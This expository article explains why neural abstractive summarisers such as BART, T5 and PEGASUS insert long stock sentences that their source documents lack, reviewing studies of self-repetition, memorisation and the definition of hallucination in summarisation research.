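# Long verbatim text in machine-written summaries that is absent from the source: where it comes from and why it is a hallucination

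## How can a summariser write text that its source does not contain?

An abstractive summariser writes a short account of a document in new wording, whereas the older extractive kind copies sentences from it. Abstractive systems sometimes produce a long, fluent stock sentence, such as an advertisement, a disclaimer or the standing introduction to a newspaper column, that has nothing to do with the document. *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers* (Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the discussion site Reddit. A user had written a very short post telling others to listen to somebody called GustavoM, with a remark about friendship and companions. The summary opened "In our series of letters from African journalists, filmmaker and columnist GustavoM" and went on to introduce his views on humans and animals.

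The post supplied the name and perhaps a faint hint of the animals, but it mentions no journalist, column or series of letters. The system added those itself. Its way of generating text easily allows it to add details that are not in the source.

### Writing one word at a time

A summariser of this kind is a neural network with two parts. The encoder turns the source document, the text that the system has to summarise, into a set of numerical vectors. The decoder then writes the summary from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, the system adds one entry to the summary, and the next step starts from the longer text. The entries, called tokens, are words or pieces of words. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, give the formula for a model of their own. Without the topic information peculiar to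 that model, it reads:

$$p(y_{i+1} \mid y_1, \ldots, y_i, D) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_i + b)$$

Here $D$ is the source document, $y_1, \ldots, y_i$ are the words written so far, $h_i$ is the decoder's internal state after those words, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training. Softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so every word in the vocabulary has a positive probability at every step, whether or not it occurs in $D$. The probability of a summary is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, so every sentence that can be built from the vocabulary also has a positive probability.

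The document enters the formula only through $h_i$. *A Discourse-Aware Attention Model for Abstractive Summarization of Long Documents* (Cohan, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2018) sets out the usual design step by step. The decoder takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors and combines it with information carried over from the words already written. Training determines how much each of the two counts. The formula also holds for a network in which the document has no influence on the output. Such a network is a language model, a system that continues text. *BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes this limiting case for its own system, which becomes equivalent to a language model if all information about the source is lost.

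The document's influence on a summary can change from one word to the next. After "In our series of letters from African", the word "journalists" is a good guess whatever the document is about. After "columnist", the sentence needs a name, and the document may well determine which name the summariser writes. The GustavoM summary fits this pattern.

The later steps don't check the summary against the document either. Most systems use beam search, which keeps a handful of partial summaries at once (five in BART's case), compares their probabilities, and ends with one that has a high probability overall. Cohan and colleagues, following *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017), did give their decoder a switch between copying a word from the source and generating one from the vocabulary. This makes copying easier, but the decoder can still generate a word at every step.

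### Two stages of training

The numbers inside the network are set in two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the trainers damage each passage in a very large body of general text, the pretraining corpus, and adjust the network so that it gives a higher probability to the missing or original text. In the second, fine-tuning, they continue from the same numbers with a much smaller set of pairs, the fine-tuning data. Each pair holds a document and a reference summary written by a person. Both stages have nearly the same aim, which is to make the right text more probable given the input.

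Fine-tuning can be brief because the summariser has already learned most of its English in pretraining. In *PEGASUS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned their model on only 1,000 document-summary pairs per dataset and still beat the best earlier results on six of twelve datasets. Some whole sentences in a summariser's output may also come from pretraining.

Salkar and colleagues studied BART (from Facebook), T5 (from Google) and PEGASUS (from Google and Imperial College London). All three have an encoder and a decoder, but they differ in how their developers corrupted the training text.

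To train BART, Lewis and colleagues masked 30% of the tokens in each passage, in runs averaging about three tokens, and shuffled the sentences. The network had to write out the whole original passage. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) removed 15% of the tokens, also in runs averaging three, and trained T5 to produce only the missing runs. In their example, they remove "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", and the network must supply those three words.

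PEGASUS was trained to write whole sentences that had been removed from its input. Zhang and colleagues scored each sentence of a document by how many words it shared with the rest, replaced each of the highest-scoring sentences with a marker, and trained the network to write the missing sentences as one continuous text. They wanted the task to resemble summarising. For the large model, they selected 45% of the sentences but left a fifth of those in place to encourage some copying.

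BART and T5 are trained mostly to fill short gaps with context on either side, while PEGASUS is trained to produce complete sentences that its input lacks. If hundreds of web pages share a removed sentence, the model can do well in training by reproducing it from memory. This training may have produced the GustavoM summary, but there are two reasons for caution. The selection rule passes over most boilerplate (standard text that many pages repeat), because a line such as "click here" shares few words with the article around it, although a column's introduction that previews its contents could score quite well under that rule. Salkar and colleagues also found BART, not PEGASUS, to be the most repetitive of the three.

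### What the three systems read

BART's pretraining corpus is about 160 gigabytes of English text that Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) assembled for an earlier model, RoBERTa. Nearly half (76 gigabytes) consists of 63 million news articles from September 2016 to February 2019. The rest is books and Wikipedia (16 gigabytes), web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times (38 gigabytes), and story-like web text (31 gigabytes).

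T5 was trained on C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus", about 750 gigabytes of text that Raffel and colleagues took from a crawl of the web in April 2019. Because web text is full of menus, error messages and duplicates, they kept only lines that end in a full stop or similar mark, dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, and removed every line containing the word "Javascript". Where the same three sentences in a row occurred more than once, they kept a single copy. A stock sentence could therefore remain on any number of pages, as long as the sentences around it differed.

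The first PEGASUS models came in two versions. One was trained on C4, which Zhang and colleagues put at 350 million web pages. The C4 page they use to illustrate their sentence selection advertises a drinks reception at a Labour Party conference. The other version was trained on HugeNews, 1.5 billion news-like articles (3.8 terabytes) from 2013 to 2019, which they collected from sources ranging from respected publishers to high-school newspapers and blogs. They later trained a third version on both. Salkar and colleagues do not specify which version they used, which makes it harder to trace a sentence to its origin.

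For their final T5 models, Raffel and colleagues mixed labelled tasks into pretraining, including summarising news from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. A sentence from that dataset could therefore have reached T5 during either pretraining or fine-tuning.

All three systems date from 2019 and 2020. Most summarising is now done with general-purpose language models, which are not fine-tuned separately for the task; a user supplies a document and asks for a summary. The older systems are still useful here because their makers described both stages of training in some detail.

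### The datasets

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, so "letters from African journalists" is a 4-gram. An n-gram in a summary is novel if it does not occur in the source document. Novelty is no fault in itself, since new wording is what an abstractive summariser is for, and the summaries that people write are full of it. Salkar and colleagues fine-tuned the three systems on five datasets and measured the human summaries in each:

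| Dataset | Source document | Reference summary | Training pairs | Average length in words (document / summary) | Novel 4-grams in reference summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | News article | The publisher's bullet points | 287,113 | 684 / 52 | 80% |
| XSum | BBC article without its first sentence | That first sentence | 204,045 | 361 / 21 | 94% |
| Scientific Papers | Research paper | Its abstract | 203,037 | 5,702 / 163 | 81% |
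| Reddit | Post | The poster's "TL;DR" ("too long, didn't read") | 67,198 | 223 / 21 | 3% |
| Randomised trials | Titles and abstracts of medical trials | Conclusions of a review of those trials | 3,721 | 2,690 / 68 | 96% |

XSum is the most relevant dataset here because the PEGASUS model that produced the GustavoM summary was fine-tuned on it. Narayan and colleagues built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. Each article's page opens with a one-sentence introduction, usually written by the article's author. They removed that sentence from the article and used it as the reference summary. Its writer meant it to introduce the article, so they had no reason to avoid facts or phrases that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Training on XSum therefore makes a model more likely to produce wording that its source lacks.

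The Reddit figure is oddly low. The GustavoM post still contains its own "tl;dr" line, and if many posts in the dataset do, those source documents include their summaries.

The medical set comes from *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (Wallace, Saha and colleagues, 2020). The paper used the "Authors' conclusions" as reference summaries, taken from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that gathers all the trials bearing on a clinical question. The set is by far the smallest of the five. BART accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so part of a source may never reach the network. Wallace and colleagues had to leave out some of the trial abstracts for this reason, and the average research paper in the table is more than five times that limit.

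### Four possible origins

A string of words in a summary can come from the source document, the fine-tuning data or the pretraining corpus. The model may also have generated a new string that appears in none of them.

The second and third origins involve verbatim memorisation, a model's ability to output a string from its training data word for word. The model stores numerical weights, not sentences, and a string counts as memorised if those weights make each successive word probable enough for the model to output the whole string. If the output changes a name or substitutes a synonym, this is called near-verbatim memorisation.

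A sentence that a summariser composes can sound as much like a quotation as one it has memorised, so composition is easy to underrate. Lewis and colleagues tested BART on news articles published after its pretraining corpus was complete, so the corpus could not have covered the events. One article described research on coral reefs off Fiji. BART's summary credited the work to a study in the journal *Science*, which the article did not support. BART must have composed the sentence as a whole, though the pattern of ending a science story with a journal's name surely came from news in its training data.

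Searching the training data can partly distinguish the possible origins of such text. Wallace and colleagues checked by string matching that none of their reference summaries occurred in BART's pretraining corpus, which rules out pretraining as a source of exact copies of those summaries. A match is harder to interpret, because the same sentence can appear in more than one dataset. When Zhang and colleagues compared XSum's test summaries with the pretraining corpus C4, 15 to 20% of them overlapped heavily with some page in it. Narayan and colleagues had divided the articles into training and test sets at random, so the summaries used for fine-tuning should overlap with C4 about as often. If a model repeats a BBC introduction, it could therefore have learned it in pretraining, fine-tuning or both.

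Parts of one sentence can also have different origins. In the GustavoM summary, the name comes from the source document, and the model may have composed the remark about humans and animals. The opening about African journalists still needs explaining. Salkar and colleagues suggested that strings like it may come from the pretraining corpus.

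## What was observed, and how often?

Salkar and colleagues found these strings while studying the broader phenomenon of self-repetition, which they define as one system's use of the same n-gram, four words or longer, in summaries of different documents. A sentence written for one document should rarely fit another, so a long string that appears in dozens of summaries probably draws little from any of their sources. Some repetition is harmless, because two match reports or two abstracts in the same field share phrases. Salkar and colleagues therefore also measured self-repetition in human summaries and treated that level as normal for each kind of text.

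They fine-tuned BART, T5 and PEGASUS on each of the five datasets and ran each fine-tuned model on the test documents of all five. Of the 75 resulting combinations, 15 tested a model on the kind of text it was fine-tuned on, and 60 involved domain shift, meaning that the model was tested on another kind. They expected misplaced phrases to be easier to spot under domain shift, since a stock phrase from medical reviews looks odd in a news summary. Including the human summaries, the study covers 731,406 summaries, about sixteen for each test document.

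### Two scores

The dataset-level score is the share of summaries that contain a sequence of four or more words that also appears in another summary in the set. If 700 of a system's 1,000 summaries contain such a sequence, the score is 0.70. A chance four-word match counts as much as a whole repeated sentence.

The score for an individual summary $i$ takes account of how much it repeats and how widely:

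$$R_i = \log\left(\sum_{k=1}^{m} N_k + 1\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of repeating n-grams in the summary, and $N_k$ is the number of summaries that contain the $k$-th of them. The logarithm keeps a few extreme summaries from dominating the results. A summary that repeats nothing scores log 1, which is zero.

The line "click here for all the latest transfer news" occurs in 73 summaries by one system. Its eight words contain five 4-grams ("click here for all", "here for all the" and so on). If each of these occurs in 73 summaries and the rest of a summary ending with the line repeats nothing, the sum is 5 × 73 = 365 and the score is ln 366, or about 5.9. The definition seems to require counting the longer runs inside the line as well, which gives fifteen n-grams in total and a score of 7.0. By comparison, a summary that shares one 4-gram with one other summary scores ln 3, or 1.1.

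### How the systems compared with people

These are the dataset-level scores for models working on the kind of text they were fine-tuned on, with the average length of the summaries in words:

| Dataset | Human | BART | T5 | PEGASUS | Average length (human / BART / T5 / PEGASUS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 52 / 103 / 58 / 53 |
| XSum | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 21 / 19 / 20 / 18 |
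| Randomised trials | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 68 / 23 / 59 / 40 |
| Scientific Papers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 163 / 97 / 81 / 97 |
| Reddit | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 21 / 20 / 22 / 23 |

On both news datasets and on the trials, all three systems reused wording across summaries more than people did. Length might explain some of this for BART on CNN/DailyMail, where its summaries were twice as long as the human ones and so had more chances to match. It can't explain the results on the other two datasets. On XSum, all three systems wrote slightly shorter summaries than the BBC's journalists and still repeated more. On the trials, BART's summaries averaged only 23 words, a third of the human length, yet every one shared a 4-gram with another. That test set also had fewer summaries to match, since it has only 466 documents.

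The Scientific Papers row is uninformative because the human score is already 0.99, and even a system that pasted the same sentence into every summary could score at most 1.00. The human score is so high because abstracts are long and full of set phrases, so nearly every one shares four words with another. On Reddit the systems scored about the same as people, perhaps because training on the reference summaries there led them to copy from the posts, and copying from different posts mostly produces different summaries.

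These figures don't measure how often summaries contain misplaced boilerplate. Any ordinary four-word phrase from news writing is enough for a match, so a score of 0.96 doesn't mean that 96% of BART's news summaries contained an advertisement.

### The stock sentences

To find out what the systems were repeating, Salkar and colleagues drew a random sample of 20 long n-grams that each appeared in more than 10 summaries. (Their introduction describes the selection a little differently, as a manual scan for repeated n-grams that clearly did not suit the domain.) Many were absent from the corresponding source documents. They published counts for four:

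| String | Fine-tuning data → test data | Summaries containing it | Reported presence in the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "click here for all the latest transfer news" | CNN/DailyMail → CNN/DailyMail (PEGASUS) | 73 of 11,490 (0.6%) | Absent |
| "this paper reports the results of an investigation" | Scientific Papers → CNN/DailyMail (BART) | 143 of 11,490 (1.2%) | In 2 of 203,037 source documents |
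| "In our series of letters from ... Farai Sevenzo considers" | XSum → CNN/DailyMail (BART) | 16 of 11,490 (0.1%) | Absent |
| "however, there is insufficient evidence to ..." | Probably randomised trials → Scientific Papers (system not named) | 1,086 of 6,440 (16.9%) | Not reported |

The transfer-news line is the only one of the four that appeared without domain shift. In the published example, PEGASUS summarised a report that a young Barcelona footballer was about to join Stoke, and ended the summary with the line. It suits the subject, but it is an invitation to follow a link that the summary doesn't contain. Salkar and colleagues did not find the string in the training set or the test set of CNN/DailyMail.

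Two of the research papers used as source documents in the fine-tuning data contain the phrase "This paper reports the results of an investigation", and shorter pieces of it are more common. In one news summary, BART inserted the phrase into an account of a murder case in Calais and then continued "into the circumstances". Another academic opening, "The past few years have seen a dramatic increase", appeared in a dozen news summaries.

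It is harder to explain why the string is so frequent than why it appears at all. The exact string occurs in about 0.001% of the training documents but in 1.2% of the news summaries, a rate more than a thousand times higher. Salkar and colleagues point to a similar pattern in earlier work on dialogue systems, where "I don't know" occurred in 0.4% of the training sentences, while four stock replies of that sort made up 32% of one system's answers. A string that is very rare in training can be common in the output, especially if its parts are common.

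The letters series is the rarest of the four and the most specific. One of the 16 summaries says that Farai Sevenzo considers the lessons of the 2013 Boston bombings. His name does not appear in any CNN/DailyMail article or summary, so no source document can have supplied it. Salkar and colleagues also report that the n-gram is absent from the XSum training set. But the string in their table reads "African-American journalists", and an exact search for it would miss a page with "African journalists".

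PEGASUS, also fine-tuned on XSum, produced the "African journalists" version for Reddit posts, including the GustavoM summary. In two further examples, it gave different posts the same summary, word for word, in which a columnist named Ahmedou Ould-Abdallah reflects on his time at the University of Cape Town. One user had praised something and hoped that a podcast would discuss it, and the other had described the business-writing classes required for a finance degree. Neither post mentions the man or the university. Salkar and colleagues give no count for the Reddit summaries.

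The "insufficient evidence" formula is far more common than the others, at about one summary in six. One summary of a physics paper states that there is insufficient evidence to support or refute the use of lattice simulations, a method for calculating the behaviour of quarks. Reviewers of medical trials word their conclusions this way, so the system very probably learned the formula in fine-tuning, although Salkar and colleagues don't report searching for it. A news summary contained a related phrase, "a lack of evidence to support" Apple's decision to sell its watch through online orders. Unlike a stray link line, these sentences make claims about the subject that a reader could easily believe.

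The four counts do not give an overall rate, because the sampling rule excluded any string that appeared in ten or fewer summaries, the sample was tiny, and the published cases are the striking ones.

### What goes with more repetition

Salkar and colleagues then used a linear regression to estimate how much a summary's score $R_i$ depends on the system, the fine-tuning data, the test data and the summary's length. The baseline is a human summary of average length from CNN/DailyMail, with a predicted score of 1.94. Each departure from the baseline adds or subtracts a fixed amount, called a coefficient.

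BART's coefficient is 1.79. The score is a logarithm, presumably a natural one, so this multiplies the count inside the logarithm by about six. The coefficients for T5 and PEGASUS are −0.11 and −0.02, roughly level with people. Both repeated more than people on news, but the regression has only one coefficient per system for all five datasets and attributes much of the repetition to the fine-tuning data rather than to the system.

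The researchers repeated the analysis with BART's summaries capped at a length of 50 wherever they had been much longer than those of T5 and PEGASUS. This applied to all five tests of the CNN/DailyMail model and to the Scientific Papers model's summaries of trials. On CNN/DailyMail itself, BART's average fell from 103 words to 37, well below the other two, but its coefficient only fell from 1.79 to 1.60. Length therefore matters a little, but BART tends to repeat itself even when its summaries are shorter.

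The fine-tuning data made an even larger difference. Compared with CNN/DailyMail, fine-tuning on the trials added 2.28, Scientific Papers added 1.43, and XSum added 0.24, while Reddit subtracted 0.37. Salkar and colleagues link the increases to two properties of the data, formulaic language and abstractiveness (the share of novel n-grams in the human summaries). The link to formulaic language looks stronger, because XSum is almost as abstractive as the trials but its coefficient is about a tenth as large. With only five datasets, neither link is well established, and the small size of the trials set may also matter.

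The regression has further terms for particular pairings of fine-tuning and test data. The largest, 2.90, belongs to models fine-tuned on the trials and applied to Scientific Papers. For BART, the predicted score of an average-length summary in that pairing is

$$1.94 + 1.79 + 2.28 + 0.55 + 2.90 = 9.46$$

where 0.55 is the coefficient for testing on Scientific Papers. A summary would reach about that score if it contained a dozen n-grams that each occurred in 1,086 summaries. The "insufficient evidence" formula could account for it almost alone.

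To test whether domain shift matters, they used a likelihood-ratio test to compare the full regression with one that lacked the pairing terms. This test measures whether the extra terms improve the fit by more than chance would. The p-value was far below their threshold of 0.001, and they concluded that applying a summariser outside its domain is associated with more repetition.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test shows only that some pairings differ from what the separate effects would predict. A pairing can differ in either direction, and the terms include models tested on their own domain. By the summed coefficients, models fine-tuned on XSum or Reddit repeated themselves least on their own kind of text, but models fine-tuned on Scientific Papers repeated themselves most on theirs, and the trials models had their second-highest scores on theirs. With more than 700,000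 summaries, even small differences pass the test's threshold, and the summaries aren't independent, because a shared phrase raises the score of every summary that contains it.

$R_i$ also depends on the size of the test set because it uses raw counts. A phrase that appears in 17% of summaries has a count of about 1,090 in the Scientific Papers test set but only 79 in the trials. This may explain part of the difference between test sets. The individual examples are better evidence of domain shift than the test is, because a model fine-tuned on news would be unlikely to write "this paper reports" when summarizing a murder report.

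### What Salkar and colleagues concluded

They suggested that a model in an unfamiliar domain may "not know what to say" and so repeat stock phrases from its training data. They wrote that the long strings they found in neither the source documents nor the fine-tuning data "may originate in pre-training data", and called for more research.

They reached the suggestion by elimination, without searching any pretraining corpus, so a model may have composed some of the strings itself. The regression can't isolate the corpus's effect either, because it treats each system as a unit. BART's coefficient combines the effects of its network, pretraining task and pretraining corpus, as they acknowledge. They also note that a newer technique for attributing words in a summary to the source or to the language model would have been more powerful than their manual inspection.

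### Later studies

The closest thing to a replication covers only medical reviews. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) examined systems that different teams had fine-tuned on the same Cochrane reviews for a public competition. It counted n-grams of five to ten words. The longer n-grams distinguish human summaries from machine summaries much better than 4-grams do, because repeated 10-grams are negligible in the human summaries but reach over 80% in the output of some systems.

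The worst of the six systems wrote "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" in 65.1% of its summaries, and a plain BART model used a similar formula in 59.1%. Even in the best system, the most frequent 8-gram appeared in 9.4% of summaries, compared with 1.5% for the human summaries. These systems were working in their own domain, so the formula can appear on a large scale without domain shift. Most of the repeated strings are dangerous because they stated the direction or strength of a medical finding.

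Wang and colleagues then looked for the strings in the data. Almost none came from the source documents. Up to 90% of the long ones occurred in the fine-tuning summaries, though this share was smaller for a system built on PEGASUS. The strings were up to 500 times rarer in the fine-tuning summaries than in the machine-written ones. For this formula at least, fine-tuning is the obvious origin, and the model overused it.

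In *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning* (2023), Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues fine-tuned BART on training sets with different limits on how often any 4-gram could occur. On XSum, the models trained on more repetition produced more names that were absent from the source document. When the researchers changed a name in a document, those models were also more likely to produce a memorized name instead of the new one. This is better evidence that repetition causes these errors than the 2022 regression, although the pattern was absent on SamSum, a small dataset of chat dialogues with little repetition.

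Their opening example shows remembered training material entering a summary. They gave an article about the US House committee investigating the January 6 Capitol riot to three systems fine-tuned on XSum: BART, PEGASUS and BRIO, which adds a further stage of training to such models. All three wrote instead about the investigation into Russia and the 2016 election, which XSum's training summaries mention several times.

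For newer models, *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) adapts the per-summary score to count only 4-grams and only the *other* summaries that contain them. It covers six models trained to follow instructions, with 500 documents each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 averaged 3.91 and the human summaries averaged 3.84. StableLM scored 4.94, but its summaries were more than twice as long. After the experimenters cut every summary of a document to the length of the shortest, GPT-4 and the human summaries both scored 2.76, and StableLM scored 2.88.

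Comparing raw scores can mislead badly if the summaries differ in length. But cutting the ends off summaries also removes the place where the transfer-news line appeared, and 500 documents are too few to catch a rare string. At the rate Salkar and colleagues found, the Farai Sevenzo sentence would appear less than once in 500 summaries. Summaries with a human-like score could therefore still contain an occasional stray sentence.

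In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) later searched a pretraining corpus for grammatical patterns rather than wording. They replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" became a pattern of articles, adjectives and nouns. About 95% of the models' film-review summaries contained a repeated six-word pattern, compared with 38% on average for the human summaries and the original reviews. They could search the pretraining data of one model, OLMo, because its developers had published it. About 75% of OLMo's repeated patterns were among the 50,000 most common in a sample of that data, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences. This links a habit of phrasing to pretraining, but sharing a grammatical pattern is very different from reproducing a whole sentence, such as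 the one about African journalists.

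## Why is this text a hallucination, even when it is true?

Salkar and colleagues call the stray strings hallucinations. Researchers who study summarising use that word for any text that the source document doesn't support, wherever the words came from and whether or not they are true. The term therefore covers a sentence that a model may have copied exactly from a real web page, if the source doesn't support it, even though in everyday use the word suggests that a system has made something up.

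### Support and truth

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definitions. A hallucination is a run of words in a summary that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count. A summary with no hallucinations is faithful. A summary is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the document says so.

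A detail in a summary can be true but unfaithful to the source. One system, summarising an article about the London mayoral election, correctly gave the year as 2016, but the article didn't mention the year. A summary can also be faithful but false, if it repeats a mistake in the article.

Maynez and colleagues also divide hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, as when one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" although the same article named him as a likely candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document lacks, as when another system changed Zac Goldsmith's first name to Nigel. More recent work, such as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), usually defines the two kinds slightly differently, with intrinsic hallucinations contradicting the source and extrinsic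 ones adding content that it doesn't support.

The two versions classify part of the GustavoM summary differently. The Reddit post names GustavoM but doesn't mention his job. Under the 2020 wording, "columnist GustavoM" is arguably intrinsic, because it misuses a name from the post. Under the newer wording it is extrinsic, because nothing in the post contradicts it. The opening about letters from African journalists is extrinsic under both.

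### How often summaries go beyond their source

Maynez and colleagues took 500 random articles from XSum's test set and five summaries of each, one by the BBC's journalist and four by machines. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 pairs and marked any unsupported words. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked the same word. The figures are percentages of summaries, and the last column is the difference between two figures in their results:

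| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Hallucinated but factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen (can copy words from the source) | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
| TConvS2S (Narayan and colleagues' model) | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 |
| TranS2S (no pretraining) | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| BertS2S (pretrained) | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
| BBC journalist | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | Not rated |

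By this test, the journalists hallucinated about as often as the machines. Their introductions included facts they knew but left out of the rest of the article, and the test counts those facts as hallucinations. The label alone therefore can't distinguish a good BBC introduction from a summary that ends with an advertisement.

A second round of rating did distinguish the machines from the journalists, assuming the journalists' additions were true. Annotators checked 1,869 machine summaries against the source, Wikipedia and Google, and called a summary factual only if they found support for everything in it. Across the four systems, all three annotators agreed that about 7% of the hallucinated summaries were factual. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, which is a little too strong, because the other 93% of summaries include some on which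 the annotators disagreed and probably some that they couldn't verify.

### Why an exact copy still counts

Suppose that a BBC page really does introduce a letter by the columnist Farai Sevenzo, that BART has memorised the introduction, and that it reproduces it word for word in the summary of a *Daily Mail* article. The classification goes like this:

1. Take the run of words in question, here the introduction.
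2. Look for anything in the *Daily Mail* article that states it or lets a reader infer it. The article doesn't mention Sevenzo or a series of letters, so the words are a hallucination.
3. Check whether they rearrange or contradict something in the article. They don't, so the hallucination is extrinsic.

The test uses only the source document and the summary, so the BBC page doesn't affect the result. The result would be the same if BART had composed the sentence from scratch. A match with a training page can explain why the model wrote the sentence, but the *Daily Mail* article still doesn't support it.

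A memorised sentence that happens to fit the document is faithful, even if the document had no influence on it.

A true sentence can become false when it is copied word for word into another text. "Our series" is accurate on the BBC's page because "our" means the BBC and the page belongs to the series. In a summary of a Reddit post, the same words imply that the post belongs to a series of letters, which is false. "This paper reports" has the same problem in a news summary, as does "click here" in a text with no link. Many stock sentences refer to the page they appear on, which is partly why they look odd elsewhere.

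### When outside knowledge is welcome

People often add background to summaries, and readers may welcome it. Maynez and colleagues accept hallucinations that improve a summary and agree with both the document and relevant background knowledge, though they note that researchers have reached no consensus on this.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of an article on migration that refers only to "Mr Juncker", whom BART's summary calls "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are correct and useful. They also labelled all 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries that BART had written for XSum articles. The source supported 68% of these entities. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, 14.8% were unsupported and either false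 or impossible to verify, and 1.9% were intrinsic errors. So about 30% of the entities were extrinsic hallucinations, and about half of those were factual.

Half is much higher than the 7% in the earlier study. Part of the gap comes from counting whole summaries, because one wrong name makes a summary non-factual no matter how many other details are right. Cao and colleagues also judged only entities, and a sentence can get all its names right but still misreport what happened. BART is also a stronger system than the four that Maynez and colleagues tested. I expect all three differences to matter, but neither study can separate their effects.

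Cao and colleagues also tried to find out where BART had learned the true additions. They trained two models to fill in a missing entity, given the source document and the rest of the summary. Both started from BART and so shared its pretraining, but one then learned from XSum and the other from CNN/DailyMail. For each entity $e$ they compared the two probabilities:

$$\sigma(e) = \log \frac{P_{\text{XSum}}(e)}{P_{\text{CNN/DM}}(e)}$$

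If BART had learned a fact in pretraining, both models should give it a fairly high probability, and $\sigma$ should be near zero. For a large share of the factual hallucinations, the XSum model gave a high probability and the CNN/DailyMail model gave a very low one. Cao and colleagues concluded that much of this knowledge came from XSum, the fine-tuning data.

The XSum model may instead have learned to add facts stored in both models, because XSum's reference summaries are full of added background. A second check counts against this explanation. For each entity, the researchers retrieved the ten most similar training documents from each dataset. Entities with $\sigma$ of 5 or more appeared 2.19 times on average in the XSum documents and 0.77 times in the CNN/DailyMail ones. For entities with $\sigma$ of zero or less, the averages were much closer, at 2.85 and 2.46. Fine-tuning therefore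 looks like a source of such knowledge, at least for single names and titles, though the experiment didn't cover whole sentences.

The stray strings don't improve a summary even when they are true, because an addition must also be relevant. Juncker's title helps because it identifies someone in the article, whereas the existence of a BBC series is irrelevant to a Reddit post on business-writing classes.

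### Text that asserts nothing

"Click here for all the latest transfer news" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false. "Noise" may seem a more natural name for it than "hallucination".

One recent definition supports this view. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, start by choosing a reference that settles what is true, which for summarising is the source document. They then break the output $y$ into its set of claims $C(y)$ and mark each claim $c$ as true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if and only if

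$$\exists\, c \in C(y) : T(x, c) = \text{false}$$

where $x$ is the input and $T$ assigns the marks. Taken literally, the transfer-news line adds no claim to $C(y)$, so it can't be a hallucination.

But the line does imply that there is a link, and its place in a summary implies that the article contained something of the kind. Both implications are false. Liu and colleagues don't specify how to extract claims, so whoever designs the evaluation decides whether these implications belong in $C(y)$. The definition of Maynez and colleagues avoids this problem because it applies to runs of words, whether or not they are claims.

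It is still fair to call this text "noise" in the data because it isn't useful, but in a summary it is also a hallucination because the source doesn't contain it. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2022), in *LED down the rabbit hole*, removed hyperlinks, copyright statements and funding details from trial abstracts before using them to train summarisers. If a football report had ended with the transfer-news line and PEGASUS had copied it, the summary would have been just as bad but faithful to its source.

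The label "hallucination" is also a poor measure of harm. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) criticises the standard categories for describing how a text relates to a reference but not how it affects the reader. For example, a dead link that is absent from the source counts as a hallucination, but most readers will ignore it.

### A formula that can replace a finding

"There is insufficient evidence" is much harder to ignore. The formula is often correct, but when the reviewers found a benefit, it contradicts them.

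Otmakhova and colleagues compared 23 versions of a summariser on Cochrane reviews and rated samples of the output by hand. Every summary they rated from one fully fine-tuned version included a claim that evidence was lacking. Only 40% of that version's summaries matched the direction of the reviewers' findings, although some of the mismatches may involve the wrong patients or treatments. A plainer version included the claim in 35% of its summaries and matched the direction in 60%.

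According to the plainer version's summary of one review, advance directives for people with mental illness may reduce compulsory hospital admissions. According to five other summaries, there was "insufficient evidence" to support using them. All six summaries were based on the same trials, but a doctor could draw opposite conclusions from them.

A summariser can also be dangerous if it omits the formula when the evidence is insufficient. For *MS2* (2021), a dataset of about 20,000 medical reviews, annotators compared the main finding of 133 machine summaries with that of the reviewers. The system turned five positive findings into "insufficient evidence", but turned 19 verdicts of insufficient evidence into positive findings.

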